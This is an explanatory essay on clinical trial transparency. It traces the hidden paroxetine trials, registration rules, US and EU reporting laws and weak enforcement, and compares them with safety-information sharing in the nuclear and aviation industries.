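Doctors and the experts who write treatment guidelines try to weigh all the trials of a drug together. Suppose a company runs three trials of equal size. In the first, 10 more patients per 100 recover on the drug than on a placebo (a dummy pill). In the second, the two groups do equally well. In the third, 4 fewer patients per 100 recover on the drug. The average benefit is (10 + 0 − 4) ÷ 3, or 2 patients per 100. If the company publishes only the first trial, doctors will think the drug is five times as effective as it is, even though every number in the article is correct.

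Hidden trials can also endanger people who volunteer for later ones. Zarin, Ide and colleagues (2007), in *Issues in the Registration of Clinical Trials*, give the example of TGN1412, an experimental immune drug that had catastrophic effects on six volunteers. Researchers testing a similar drug need to know about that trial, but they can't find it if the company has identified the drug only by a private serial number.

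Researchers and journals were also at fault. *Trial Registration* (Rennie, 2004) estimated that researchers had reported only about half of the roughly one million trials conducted in the previous 56 years. Journals preferred trials with clear, positive results, as their editors later admitted.

### A law that companies could ignore

In 1997 Congress ordered the government to set up a public registry of trials. Congress wanted to help seriously ill people find experimental treatments, so the law covered only drugs for serious or life-threatening conditions and did not require companies to post results. The National Library of Medicine opened the registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000.

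The law had no enforcement mechanism, and many companies did not comply. *Clinical Trials Reporting and Publication* (Williams and Thaul, 2004) cites a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) analysis which found that sponsors had registered only 48% of cancer drug trials in 2002. For some other serious diseases, a preliminary review put the figure below 10%. Some entries did not name the drug or the company.

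Voluntary registries did no better. Glaxo Wellcome announced one in the late 1990s and seems to have abandoned it after a merger in 2000. The British industry association set up another in May 2003. Fifteen months later, Rennie found that the firm running it listed 40 companies, but only six had posted anything.

### The paroxetine trials

GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), formed by a merger in 2000, sold the antidepressant paroxetine as Paxil in the United States and Seroxat in Britain. The FDA had approved it only for adults, but American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other uses. In 2002 they wrote about 2.1 million paroxetine prescriptions for children and adolescents. According to the New York Attorney General's *Complaint* of June 2004, GSK had tested the drug against a placebo in three trials of young people with depression.

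| Trial | Did paroxetine work better than the placebo? | "Emotional lability", paroxetine and placebo | Published by June 2004? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 329 | Not on either primary measure; yes on three of five secondary ones | 6.5% and 1.1% | Yes, in 2001 |
| Study 377 | No | 4.4% and 3.2% | No, though GSK presented some of it at a 1999 conference |
| Study 701 | No; the placebo did better on the primary measure | 3.6% and 1.4%, among those followed to the end | No |

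A primary measure is the outcome that researchers choose in advance as the main test of a drug. GSK used the label "emotional lability" for a group of side effects that included suicidal thoughts and acts, crying, and mood swings. Few patients in any one trial had these side effects. In Study 329, six of 93 patients on paroxetine and one of 89 on the placebo had them, which is one reason doctors needed to see all three trials.

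In October 1998, staff at SmithKline Beecham, which later became part of GSK, wrote a memo on what to do with the first two trials. They advised the company to "effectively manage the dissemination of these data" to limit commercial harm. According to CMAJ (2004), the Canadian medical journal that obtained the memo, the staff also thought it would be "commercially unacceptable" to state that the drug had not been shown to work. They recommended publishing a full article only on Study 329.

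The 2001 article, two of whose authors worked for GSK, concluded that paroxetine was generally well tolerated and effective in adolescents. A GSK product manager sent it to the sales force with a note praising the drug's "REMARKABLE Efficacy and Safety". The note included a standard instruction not to show the article to doctors, but New York argued that salespeople had no other use for it.

Regulators saw all three trials before most doctors did. GSK gave them to the FDA in 2002, when the company applied to sell paroxetine for obsessive-compulsive disorder in children. In June 2003 the British regulator advised against using the drug for depression in under-18s, after estimating that it raised the risk of self-harm and suicidal behaviour by a factor of 1.5 to 3.2. GSK then told British doctors in a letter that the trials had failed to show a benefit. It did not send that letter to American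 doctors, although the FDA also recommended against paroxetine for under-18s with depression that month.

New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GSK on 2 June 2004 for "repeated and persistent fraud". GSK replied that it had given regulators the safety data they required and had told doctors about the trials through posters, letters and meetings. This defence has some merit for Study 377, but conference posters reach few family doctors.

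GSK, still denying fraud, settled on 26 August for $2.5 million, so no court ruled on whether hiding the trials was illegal. The payment equalled about three hours of the company's 2002 earnings. The disclosure terms mattered more. According to Pink Sheet's *GSK Settles On Paxil Data Disclosure*, GSK had to post summaries of all trials completed since December 2000, and of older ones likely to affect a doctor's judgment. For new drugs, it had to post them within 10 months of the start of sales. It also had to maintain the registry for ten years (Kondro 2004, *New standard of disclosure set for clinical trials*).

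The registry soon cost GSK far more than the settlement had. In 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen used it to combine trials of the company's diabetes drug rosiglitazone and found a higher risk of heart attacks. But the settlement bound only one company and dealt mainly with trial results for drugs already on sale. If a company posts only results, it can leave out a trial that nobody outside the company knows it started.

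### The journal editors' rule

In September 2004 the editors of eleven medical journals, including the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *The Lancet*, announced that they would no longer consider unregistered trials for publication. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' *Clinical Trial Registration* required researchers to register any trial that began after 1 July 2005 before enrolling the first patient, and gave them until 13 September 2005 to register trials already under way. The registry had to be free, searchable and run by a non-profit body, and the editors knew of only one that qualified, ClinicalTrials.gov. The editors exempted the earliest safety trials and did not ask for results.

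The editors had no legal power over drug companies, but they controlled publication in leading journals. Companies wanted to publish there because an article in a leading journal persuades doctors to prescribe a drug, as GSK's sales department evidently understood. The editors could also enforce their rule easily, by asking for a registration number with each submission.

The most important feature of the rule was that companies had to register a trial before they knew its result. Suppose a company gives a trial a 40% chance of success and expects a successful trial in a leading journal to earn it $50 million. Registering would cost it $5 million, by helping competitors and raising awkward questions if the trial fails. The company registers because doing so preserves an expected gain of $20 million (0.4 × $50 million), which exceeds the cost. If it could wait for the result, it would register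 only successful trials and conceal the others.

Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, counted the entries before and after the September deadline.

| Type of entry | 20 May 2005 | 11 October 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' trials | 2,064 | 4,734 |
| Trials by universities, foundations and others | 273 | 4,825 |
| US federal agencies' trials | 8,688 | 9,796 |
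| Observational studies, all sponsors | 2,128 | 3,359 |
| Total | 13,153 | 22,714 |

The number of registered trials rose by 73% in under five months. New registrations stayed high afterwards, at about 220 a week over the next year and a half, compared with about 30 a week before September 2005.

Companies were under other pressure at the time. New York had sued GSK, Merck had withdrawn its painkiller Vioxx over heart risks, and members of Congress were proposing new laws. These pressures don't explain why universities suddenly registered thousands of trials, or why registrations peaked around 13 September. The 1997 law covered only trials that needed the FDA's permission to test an experimental drug. Other trials made up 4% of companies' entries in May but 45% of those they added by October. The editors' rule is the best explanation for these additions.

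Companies sometimes registered trials without disclosing much about them. In May 2005, Merck had entered a phrase such as "investigational drug" in place of the drug's name in 120 of its 132 drug and vaccine trials. The editors complained publicly about such entries that month, and by October Merck had only one left, while GSK still had 48 among its 232 trials. Companies were also vague about what they were measuring. Zarin and colleagues checked 657 descriptions of primary measures from the ten largest companies and found that only 31% specified both the measure and when researchers would take it. When an entry lacks these details, a company can look at the data and then report whichever measure came out best.

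### What the industry wanted to keep back

The industry preferred to set its own rules for disclosure. In January 2005 the European, international, Japanese and American trade associations (EFPIA, IFPMA, JPMA and PhRMA) published their *Joint Position on the Disclosure of Clinical Trial Information*. Member companies would register all trials except exploratory ones within 21 days of the start of enrolment, and the associations adopted the editors' two deadlines. Companies would also post results, which the editors had not requested, but generally only for drugs on sale somewhere in the world. Each company would check its own compliance, and there were no penalties.

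The associations left several of the editors' required details out of their list. At a workshop in June 2005, described in National Academies Press' *Content of a Clinical Trial Registry*, industry representatives explained what they sometimes wanted to delay:

- **The hypothesis, the drug and its comparator**, which show what the company is developing.
- **The primary and secondary measures**, which competitors could use to copy a research programme without paying for the expertise behind it.
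- **The expected completion date**, because missing a published date could hurt the share price, especially at a small company with only one or two drugs.

Alan Breier, chief medical officer of Eli Lilly, gave the example of a hormone-related drug whose late-stage trials would take six years and cost more than $100 million. He argued that if Lilly published the whole plan at the start, a competitor could copy it and perhaps reach the market first, while patients could not get the drug for six years anyway. Jeffrey Drazen, editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, replied that a competitor who copied the plan would always be behind. Breier's worry is reasonable if the competitor is larger and can recruit patients faster, but that would not happen often. Lilly's representative said the company would want to delay publication in only a minority of cases.

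Others doubted that companies had much to protect. Patty Delaney, an FDA official who had taken part in a trial herself, pointed out that researchers have to tell patients what a trial involves, and that patients discuss it online. Alfred Sandrock of the biotechnology company Biogen Idec thought the industry had "precious few secrets". He said a company could register that it was measuring brain shrinkage over 12 months without revealing how it would take or analyse the scans.

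Between May and October 2005, Pfizer filled in the primary outcome measure for 221 of its 224 new trial registry entries, while Novartis did so for 8 of 239. Both were large companies with valuable research to protect, so the difference probably had more to do with company policy than with trade secrets.

As a compromise, some sponsors and editors discussed a "lockbox", in which a third party would hold the sensitive details until later. Journal editors could check that a company had followed its plan, but competitors could not read it. Patient representatives at the workshop mostly accepted some form of this. Deborah Zarin, the director of ClinicalTrials.gov, explained that if suicidal behaviour was only ever a secondary measure, and secondary measures were secret, nobody reviewing a drug could tell how many trials had looked for it.

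### The 2007 statute, the 2017 rule and the European Union

The editors' rule did not affect trials that nobody meant to publish, and it did not require anyone to report results. State legislators had begun to act on their own. National Academies Press' *Current Registry Activities* counted 55 bills in 20 states, and Maine passed a law that made companies post results. Companies that ran trials in many states had reason to prefer a single federal law. In September 2007 Congress passed one, the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, which also overrode state registration laws. A federal rule that took effect in January 2017 filled in the details and extended the duty to report results. The European Union's main law on clinical trials is Regulation 536/2014, which has applied since January 2022.

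| | US statute of 2007 | US rule of 2017 | EU Regulation 536/2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials covered | Controlled drug trials after the first phase, and many trials of medical devices | The same | All clinical trials of medicines |
| Registration | Within 21 days of enrolling the first patient | The same | Before the trial starts, through the application for permission |
| Results | Within a year of completion, for approved products | Also for unapproved products, with a possible delay of up to two more years | Within a year of the trial's end, usually six months for trials in children |
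| Other documents | None | The full protocol and the plan for statistical analysis | A summary for lay readers, and the full study report after a decision on marketing the drug |
| Penalties | Up to $10,000, then up to $10,000 a day if the violation continues for more than 30 days after notice; loss of federal grants | The same, adjusted for inflation | Set by each member country |

The results must include the primary and secondary measures and serious side effects, whether or not they favour the drug. In 2007, journal editors announced that they would not treat brief results posted in the registry as prior publication, which removed one excuse for withholding results. The FDA was slow to use its new penalties, but in theory a large company that ignored a notice for a year could owe more than $3 million.

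On the disputed details, the industry mostly lost. Congress required drug companies to register the treatment, the measures and the expected completion date at the start of a trial, though they can still use a serial number for a drug that has no official name. Device makers did better. Under an arrangement much like the lockbox, the government withholds a device's registration details until the FDA clears or approves it.

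The statute might not have exposed every paroxetine trial. GSK ran one of them, Study 377, in Europe, South America and elsewhere. The statute covers a foreign trial only if it has some link to the United States, such as an FDA application or a drug exported from there, while the editors' rule applies wherever a trial is run.

European companies have had to enter their trials in an official database since May 2004, but at first only regulators could read it. The public gained access to much of it in 2011. Under the 2014 regulation, a company cannot legally start a trial until it has registered the details and received permission. People continued to disagree about when trial documents should be published. Companies could at first postpone publication of some documents for up to seven years after a trial ended. In June 2024 the European Medicines Agency abolished these deferrals, and in return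 it now publishes fewer documents.

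## Whether trial results are reported and what rivals learn from them

Many sponsors, the organisations legally responsible for trials, have missed the American and European deadlines for posting results, and regulators have hardly ever punished them.

### Who reports on time

In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre used a copy of the whole American registry from 16 September 2019. They applied the 2017 rule to identify trials whose results were due, excluding those with official permission to delay. They counted a trial as reported once its sponsor had submitted results, even if registry staff were still checking them, and did not judge the quality of the results.

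The closest European equivalent covers the first 234 trials to reach their reporting deadline on the register the EU opened in 2022. Its lead author, Bruckner, runs TranspariMED, a group that campaigns for trial reporting. He writes in *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* that the findings surprised him because he had expected only a handful of trials to be missing.

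| | Trials due | On time | Late | Missing or incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US registry, September 2019 | 4,209 | 1,722 (41%) | 964 (23%) | 1,523 (36%) |
| New EU register, first trials due | 234 | 116 (50%) | 20 (9%) | 98 (42%) |

The European researchers applied a stricter test, since they read the documents. A June letter from Health Action International (2026) and 19 other health groups breaks down the 98 failures. For 47 trials, sponsors had uploaded no scientific results. For another 47, they had uploaded a document that left out the number of participants, the main outcome data or both. For the other four, they had omitted only the summary for lay readers. Some of the "results" documents stated that nobody had analysed the data yet. If the researchers had only checked for a document, as the American study did, they would have counted about 20% of trials as missing results instead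 of 42%.

This also helps to explain a much better figure from November 2026. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) now publishes the share of due trials without results, which is below 10% according to *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* (Bruckner, 2026). Some of the improvement is probably real, because sponsors had begun receiving email reminders that summer. But regulators do not appear to check whether the documents contain the required data, and a sponsor can still get a trial counted as reported by submitting an empty document.

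In the United States, an FDA review in 2026 found no results for 29.6% of the trials that were "highly likely" to be required to report them. This was down from 36% in 2019, although the FDA drew up its list differently. On 30 March it sent reminders to more than 2,200 sponsors and researchers about over 3,000 trials, according to Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026). Some of these sponsors may already have submitted something, since Citeline's *FDA Nudges Sponsors To Disclose Clinical Trial Results* (2026) notes that the FDA also wanted people to finish the registry's quality review, in which staff send back entries with errors.

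Companies report trial results on time more often than universities do, although companies have more commercial reasons to hide a bad result. After allowing for differences such as the type and size of trial sponsor, DeVito and colleagues found that a company's odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities, hospitals and other non-commercial sponsors outside government. If a university had a 25% chance of meeting the deadline, a similar company would have about a 50% chance. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest rate of on-time reporting, at 31%.

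Experience mattered even more. Sponsors with the most registered trials had about 12 times the smallest sponsors' odds of reporting on time. A large drug company employs people to file results, while a hospital doctor who runs one trial may not know about the deadline. This suggests much of the missing evidence comes from disorganisation rather than concealment. But among trials that missed the deadline, company trials were more likely than non-commercial ones to stay unreported, as one would expect if a smaller share of companies' missed deadlines were accidental.

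### A fine that nobody has paid

The FDA usually starts with a private warning, called a pre-notice. If the sponsor does not respond adequately, the agency can issue a public notice of noncompliance, which it must do before imposing daily fines. By April 2026, the FDA had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight notices of noncompliance since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*.

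FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on enforcement listed the same eight formal notices in July 2026 and showed no fine for any of them. Five went to companies, two to individual doctors and one to a foundation. None went to any of the world's largest drug companies. Russo (2026) reported in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* that the agency sent letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October.

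DeVito and colleagues estimated that the FDA could have collected more than $4 billion in fines by September 2019. But the FDA has sent ten formal letters since April 2021, or about two a year, and roughly 3,000 trials lack results. A sponsor with one such trial therefore has about a 1 in 1,500 chance of receiving a letter in a given year. Even if the letter led to a fine of $3.6 million, about a year at the statute's original maximum rate, the expected cost would be $3.6 million ÷ 1,500, or $2,400. The sponsor could avoid even that by posting its results after the letter arrived.

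The FDA told DeVito and colleagues in 2018 that it wanted voluntary compliance without legal action. It took the same approach in 2026, describing its March reminders as "an extra step" before it considered going further, according to BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public*. A regulator with limited staff can reasonably try persuasion first, but after nearly two decades, sponsors have little reason to expect anything beyond persuasion.

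European sponsors have faced even less risk of punishment. EMA runs the trial register, but member states supervise the trials and decide on penalties, as EMA's *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026) explains. According to Citeline's *CTIS results in the spotlight*, no country had punished anyone for failing to report results on the register by around August 2026. The possible fines are also small for a drug company. An older survey in RAPS's *Euro Roundup*, a regulatory news digest, put most countries' maximum fines between €25,000 and €50,000, and Belgium's at €250,000.

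Yet most sponsors report eventually, so they must have reasons other than fines. Public embarrassment seems to help. In 2019 a parliamentary committee pressed British universities about their missing results. By May 2021 leading British non-commercial sponsors had posted results for 94% of their due trials on Europe's older register, compared with 55% for a group of 59 such sponsors across Europe.

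The FDA also has more influence when a company needs something from it. It often approves a drug on condition that the company carry out further studies. RAPS's *Study*, a report on research published in July 2026, says that companies had completed these commitments for nearly nine in ten drugs and that the vast majority of the results were public. Unlike a small company whose only drug has failed, those companies still had a product on the market and a continuing relationship with the agency.

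### What happened to the medical evidence

Counting the missing results requires a list of trials that does not depend on publication. Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had reviewed drugs for the FDA, used the agency's files. A company seeking approval has to report its trials of the drug, including the failures, to the FDA, and the files show each trial's primary measure.

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared FDA files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the published articles. The FDA had judged 38 trials positive, and companies published 37 of them. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made the drug look successful, and three were published as unsuccessful. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared successful, while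 the FDA had judged 51% of all 74 trials positive.

The omissions also made the drugs look stronger. A drug's effect size is the average difference between drug and placebo divided by the spread of patients' scores. Across all 12 drugs, it was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher. Even in the FDA's data, the drugs worked better than a placebo on average, though the benefit was small.

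Turner and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2022 with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants, which the FDA had approved between 2008 and 2013. Half of these trials had failed, almost the same proportion as before, but this time companies had published seven of the 15 failures accurately. The gap between the effect size in the journals and the one in the FDA's data fell from 0.10 to 0.05.

The timing of the improvement fits both the journal editors' 2005 rule and the 2007 law, but comparing older drugs with newer ones cannot separate their effects. The makers of antidepressants had also been frightened by the paroxetine lawsuit and embarrassed by Turner's 2008 article. With only four newer drugs, a policy change at one or two companies could account for much of the improvement. The study shows that registration did not end selective publication, since eight of the 15 failures were still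 missing from the journals or misreported there.

Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin studied whether registering a trial stops researchers from switching to a more favorable main outcome after seeing the data. Their paper, *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US government's heart institute.

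| Published | Trials | Significant benefit on the main outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2000 | 30 | 17 (57%) |
| 2000 or later | 25 | 2 (8%) |

None of the earlier trials had been on a public registry from the start, while all of the later ones were registered. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on a measure of heart health other than their main one. If researchers had been free to present that measure as the main one, they could have claimed success in about half of the later trials, almost as large a share as before 2000.

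This is suggestive, but medicine changed over the same period. By 2000 heart patients were already taking statins and better blood pressure drugs, so it was harder for a new treatment to improve on their care. Researchers may also have tested the most promising ideas first. The study has no group of unregistered trials from after 2000, so we can't tell from it how much of the fall was due to registration. These were also government trials, whose sponsor had no product to sell, so the effect on drug companies could be larger or smaller.

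### What a competitor's failure teaches

A company can use a rival's trial result to decide whether to continue its own research. A rival's failure may be a sign that the company's own drug will fail too, which is a reason to stop, but it also removes a competitor from the market, which is a reason to continue.

Suppose two companies are testing drugs that act on the same protein. There is a 50% chance that blocking the protein helps patients. If it does, each drug has a 60% chance of success, and if it does not, both will fail. Each drug therefore starts with a 30% chance of success. The second company's next trial costs $100 million, and success would be worth $400 million. The expected return is 0.3 × $400 million, or $120 million, so the company goes ahead.

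Then the first company's drug fails. The chance that the protein matters falls to about 29%, and the second company's chance of success falls to about 17%. With its competitor gone, success might now be worth $500 million, but the expected return is only about $86 million, so the company should stop. If its drug had relied on an unrelated mechanism, its chance of success would have stayed at 30%, its expected return would have risen to $150 million, and it would have had more reason to continue.

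In *Trials and Terminations* (2021), Joshua Krieger, an economist at Harvard Business School, tested whether a competitor's failure makes companies more likely to drop their own drug projects, because of what they learn about the science, or less likely, because the market is less crowded. He compared how often companies dropped projects after news of a failure with how often they dropped similar projects that the news did not affect. Companies reacted most when the failed drug was for the same disease and used the same technology as their own, which made them more than twice as likely to abandon their project. In general, what they learned about the science outweighed the attraction of a less crowded market.

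Krieger's method accounts for general trends, such as a year when money is short and every company cuts back. It cannot completely rule out that two companies dropped their projects for the same unreported reason, for example because both had heard of discouraging laboratory results. Companies also learn of failures from press releases, conferences and commercial databases, often long before results reach a registry, so the study shows that companies respond to such news but does not measure how much compulsory reporting adds.

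Companies sometimes keep developing a type of drug even after a rival's version fails very publicly. In December 2006 Pfizer ended a trial of torcetrapib, a drug that raised "good" cholesterol, after 82 patients taking it had died, compared with 51 in the comparison group. Roche, Merck and Eli Lilly were developing drugs that blocked the same protein. Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure, which the other drugs did not seem to do, so the three companies could argue that this side effect had caused the deaths. All three went on to large trials. Roche stopped in 2012 and Lilly in 2015 because their drugs did not prevent heart attacks. Merck's drug reduced them slightly, but in 2017 the company decided not to seek approval.

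Pfizer's disclosure made these trials safer because the other companies knew to look for the same side effect. It did not persuade them to abandon the idea, and finding out whether it worked took another decade and tens of thousands of patients. Each company had some reason to think its own drug was different, and the reward for being right was very large.

There is less evidence on how the disclosure laws themselves affected investment. Cyrus Aghamolla and Richard Thakor studied the 2007 statute in *Do Mandatory Disclosure Requirements for Private Firms Increase the Propensity of Going Public?* (2022). Before the statute, private companies could disclose less about their trials than public companies could. Once the law removed much of that advantage, the private companies it affected became more likely to go public. Going public raises money, so the law may have helped some companies expand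 their research, although the study's main result concerns their financing rather than how fast they developed drugs.

Disclosure therefore seems to make companies stop particular projects without slowing the industry down. A company that drops a hopeless drug can spend the money on a better one, and patients avoid a pointless trial. The companies in Krieger's study did not need to agree with one another to stop, because each was protecting its own money. If a failure had shown that their drugs would probably sell well but might harm people who never took them, they would have had little financial reason to stop.

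The rules also limit what competitors can learn, and how soon. The EU register withholds the results of the earliest trials in adults, its "Category 1", until 30 months after the trial ends, according to EMA's *CTIS public portal* (2024). A company can also redact the details that would help a competitor most and still count as having reported. Citeline's *Sponsors Under Fire For Excessive Data Redactions & Deferrals* describes companies redacting commercial details more carefully than universities do, sometimes covering whole pages.

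### What drug companies share directly

Drug companies do exchange some data privately. In 2012 ten of the largest founded TransCelerate BioPharma, a non-profit that tries to make trials cheaper and quicker. It later added BioCelerate, which covers research done before a drug is tested in people. Companies can use a common platform to share records that would do little to help a competitor copy a drug.

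Members of TransCelerate share patient records from the control arms of their trials, with identities removed. A control arm is the group of patients who receive a placebo or the usual treatment. Suppose a company plans to give 300 people its new drug and 300 a placebo. If records from earlier trials can replace 100 of the placebo patients, the company needs to recruit only 200 for that group, and fewer sick people go without the drug. The results can be misleading if the earlier patients were healthier or received different care, so the company has to show that they are comparable to the patients in its own trial.

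Control-arm records also help companies judge side effects. If patients with a disease often have heart attacks anyway, a few heart attacks in a small trial may have nothing to do with the drug. But a single company may have too few untreated patients to know the usual rate.

BioCelerate's members similarly pool records from toxicology, the study of a drug's harmful effects, usually in animals. Suppose 2 of 20 rats given a new compound develop tumours, and none of the 20 untreated rats do. The company might abandon the compound. But if pooled records from 2,000 untreated rats of the same breed show tumours in 8%, a group of 20 would have 1.6 cases on average without the compound, and the result looks much less alarming.

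Data on animals that did receive a compound are more useful as a warning and more sensitive. If a company shares its finding that a type of molecule damages the liver, others could avoid making it, but the record may also reveal what the company is working on. A European project called eTOX, which ran from 2010 to 2016, dealt with this by having a neutral custodian, the British non-profit Lhasa Limited, hold the data. Thirteen drug companies contributed old toxicology reports and could keep the structures of their confidential compounds hidden from one another.

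TransCelerate's members give up little by taking part in the control-arm exchange, because it leaves out the patients who took the experimental drug. GSK, for example, could have shared every placebo record from its paroxetine trials without revealing anything about how the drug had performed.

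## What made sharing last in the three industries

Drug companies voluntarily pool records of placebo patients, but many post their legally required trial results late or never. A legal duty is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient to make firms disclose. The table compares the six cases on the features that might explain the difference.

| | INPO event reports | INPO plant evaluations | Pilots' reports to NASA | Pooled airline data | Trial registration | Results reporting |
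|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Three Mile Island, 1979 | TWA crash, 1974 | Two crashes in 1996, though the pool opened only in 2007 | Hidden paroxetine trials, 2004 | The same scandal, then a 2007 law |
| Flow of information | Plant to INPO to all plants | Inspectors to the plant's chief executive, other chief executives and the insurer | Pilot to NASA to the public | Airline to MITRE to members | Company to public | Company to public |
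| Custodian | INPO | INPO | NASA | MITRE | US National Library of Medicine | US National Library of Medicine; European Medicines Agency |
| Protection for those who share | Reports stay within the industry and the NRC | Scores stay private | NASA removes names; the FAA waives most penalties | MITRE removes names; employers and the FAA do not punish accepted reports | Very little | Some delays and redactions |
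| Penalty for silence | Pressure from INPO, up to suspension | The same for ignoring findings, plus dearer insurance | None, but no waiver either | None, but no comparison with other airlines | Leading journals reject the trial | Fines that the FDA has not imposed |
| Regulator's role | Receives copies | Can close the plant | Pays for the system and grants the waiver | Pays for the pool and helps to run it | Hardly enforced the 1997 law | Mostly sends reminders |
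| Main failure | Davis-Besse did not act on warnings from other plants | Peach Bottom's owner ignored private warnings | NASA cannot make anyone act | The FAA left a dangerous helicopter route in place until the 2025 collision | Companies filed vague entries | Sponsors had posted no results for 36% of due US trials in 2019 |

Four explanations seem plausible: a crisis, common fate, protection from punishment, and an outside power that punishes silence.

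### Crises

Crises largely explain when sharing began. Utilities set up INPO within months of Three Mile Island, and medical editors announced their rule three months after New York sued GSK. The airlines' data pool fits this pattern less well, because it opened after a decade in which fatal accidents had become much rarer.

A crisis does not determine whether the resulting programme will work. After the TWA crash, the FAA and then NASA offered the same pilots almost the same immunity, less than a year apart. The FAA's programme failed, while NASA's has lasted 50 years.

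A crisis does not always lead companies to share safety information. An Uber test car was involved in a fatal crash in 2018, and General Motors' self-driving company, Cruise, cut its fleet in 2023 after a series of incidents. Yet Sandhaus and colleagues found that self-driving car companies still rarely share crash data beyond the legal minimum.

The effect of a crisis also wears off. Peter Prozesky, then chief executive of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), told the EPRI Journal (2017) that the industry's improvements had sometimes followed a "wake-up call". He wondered how the industry would keep improving as people forgot Fukushima.

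### Common fate

Common fate, in which one company's accident harms its competitors too, could explain why sharing lasted in nuclear power and aviation, but it doesn't explain drug trials. Drug companies registered their trials once journals required it, so disclosure can last without a common fate.

INPO does not yet know whether common fate will attract newcomers. Eleven reactor companies are in its programme for suppliers, and INPO has signed confidentiality agreements with seven more. But Scott Morris, a consultant and former NRC official, told Camacho that companies new to the industry have not seen INPO's benefits and are more likely to regard it as red tape.

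It is hard to tell from INPO's older members whether common fate is enough by itself, because they also faced grades, an insurer and the NRC. WANO is a better test because its members had the same common fate and used similar methods, but WANO had less power over them.

### WANO before and after Fukushima

The 1986 Chernobyl accident persuaded nuclear operators that working only within their own countries would not protect them. WANO held its inaugural meeting in Moscow on 15 May 1989. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Building on the past*, 144 companies signed its charter, which committed each to provide information as well as receive it.

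WANO's leaders have stressed ever since that nuclear operators share a common fate. At WANO's 2005 meeting, chairman William Cavanaugh warned that a serious accident anywhere could set back the industry's revival by another 15 or 20 years, Nuclear Engineering International reported. WANO (2026) made the same point on the fortieth anniversary of Chernobyl.

The founders modelled WANO on INPO. Plants send in reports of events, WANO circulates the lessons, and staff from other operators carry out peer reviews. If a plant ignored its review, WANO could visit again, write a special report and eventually confront the company's board. But INPO has tighter sanctions. The World Nuclear Association's *Cooperation in Nuclear Power* says this is because INPO works within a single country's laws and regulations. Decker and Rauhut also describe WANO's audits as "less-compelling" than INPO's.

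By 2003 several WANO members with good reputations had been in serious trouble. The Paks plant in Hungary had hosted WANO's first peer review in 1992 and was an active member. In April 2003 it badly damaged nuclear fuel in a poorly designed cleaning system that it had left largely to a contractor. Nuclear Engineering International's *Good is not good enough* describes WANO's meeting in Berlin that year, where the chairman, Hajimu Maeda, warned of a "loss of motivation to learn from others". One speaker's list of recent severe incidents included data falsification at Tepco, the Japanese company that owned Fukushima Daiichi.

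British Energy, which ran most of Britain's reactors, told the same meeting that in 2001 it had become the first company to invite WANO to review its management as well as its plants. The reviewers found that "just about everything" needed improvement, including the company's use of lessons from other operators. When they returned two years later, progress was "unacceptably slow". The company was close to insolvency by then, so it may have lacked money as well as motivation.

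In August 2011, WANO's managing director reported in *Post-Fukushima WANO* (Felgate, 2011) that 21 stations had missed the goal of a peer review every six years, and that some had gone 10 to 13 years without one. WANO asked each reactor for only one event report a year, but about 30 reactors, or 7% of the world's total, sent none. American stations were filing 30 to 40 reports each with INPO in 2007, although those reports probably included smaller events.

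Felgate said that 62% of the most important events in 2010 were directly related to experience the industry already had. Operators were repeating one another's mistakes even when somebody had described them, so more reports would not have been enough.

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded Fukushima Daiichi and led to meltdowns in three reactors. WANO's peer reviews had looked at how staff ran a plant, but not at its design or location, so reviewers would not normally have asked whether it could withstand a large wave. Felgate's examples of earlier warnings from elsewhere included a flood at Blayais in France in 1999 and a tsunami at Madras in India in 2004.

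Six days after the tsunami, WANO told its members to check their defences against floods, earthquakes and a total loss of power. Within about two months it had received replies for every commercial reactor outside the two Fukushima plants, including most or all of the 30 or so for which its routine requests had gone unanswered. The most common gap, noted 218 times, was that equipment a plant would need after an earthquake might not survive one. Fear of another Fukushima evidently made operators more willing to respond.

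WANO maintained that the accident "was not a failure of WANO" but had exposed gaps in its work, according to World Nuclear News' *Moves to strengthen WANO*. This is fair in the narrow sense that WANO had never undertaken to check whether a site was safe, but its members decided what it would check. Its chairman, Laurent Stricker, was more self-critical in April 2011, saying that the industry had been overconfident and had applied the lessons of earlier accidents to operations but not to reactor design (Physics Today, *Nuclear safety chief calls for reform*, 2011).

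In October 2011 WANO's members voted unanimously to strengthen the organization. It now reviews plants every four years, with a follow-up after two, and also reviews company headquarters. Reviewers examine emergency planning and how a plant manages the limits of its design, but they do not recommend design changes. WANO also began giving chief executives a score, as INPO does. The World Nuclear Association says sanctions would apply to members that did not comply, but it does not specify what the sanctions would be.

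The members also agreed to pay for 0.8 staff per reactor, up from 0.3. Even then, WANO's fees came to only about 5% of what a typical utility paid for insurance. Nuclear Engineering International reported that in 2013 WANO's Moscow, Paris and Tokyo centres still needed more people to keep to the new schedule.

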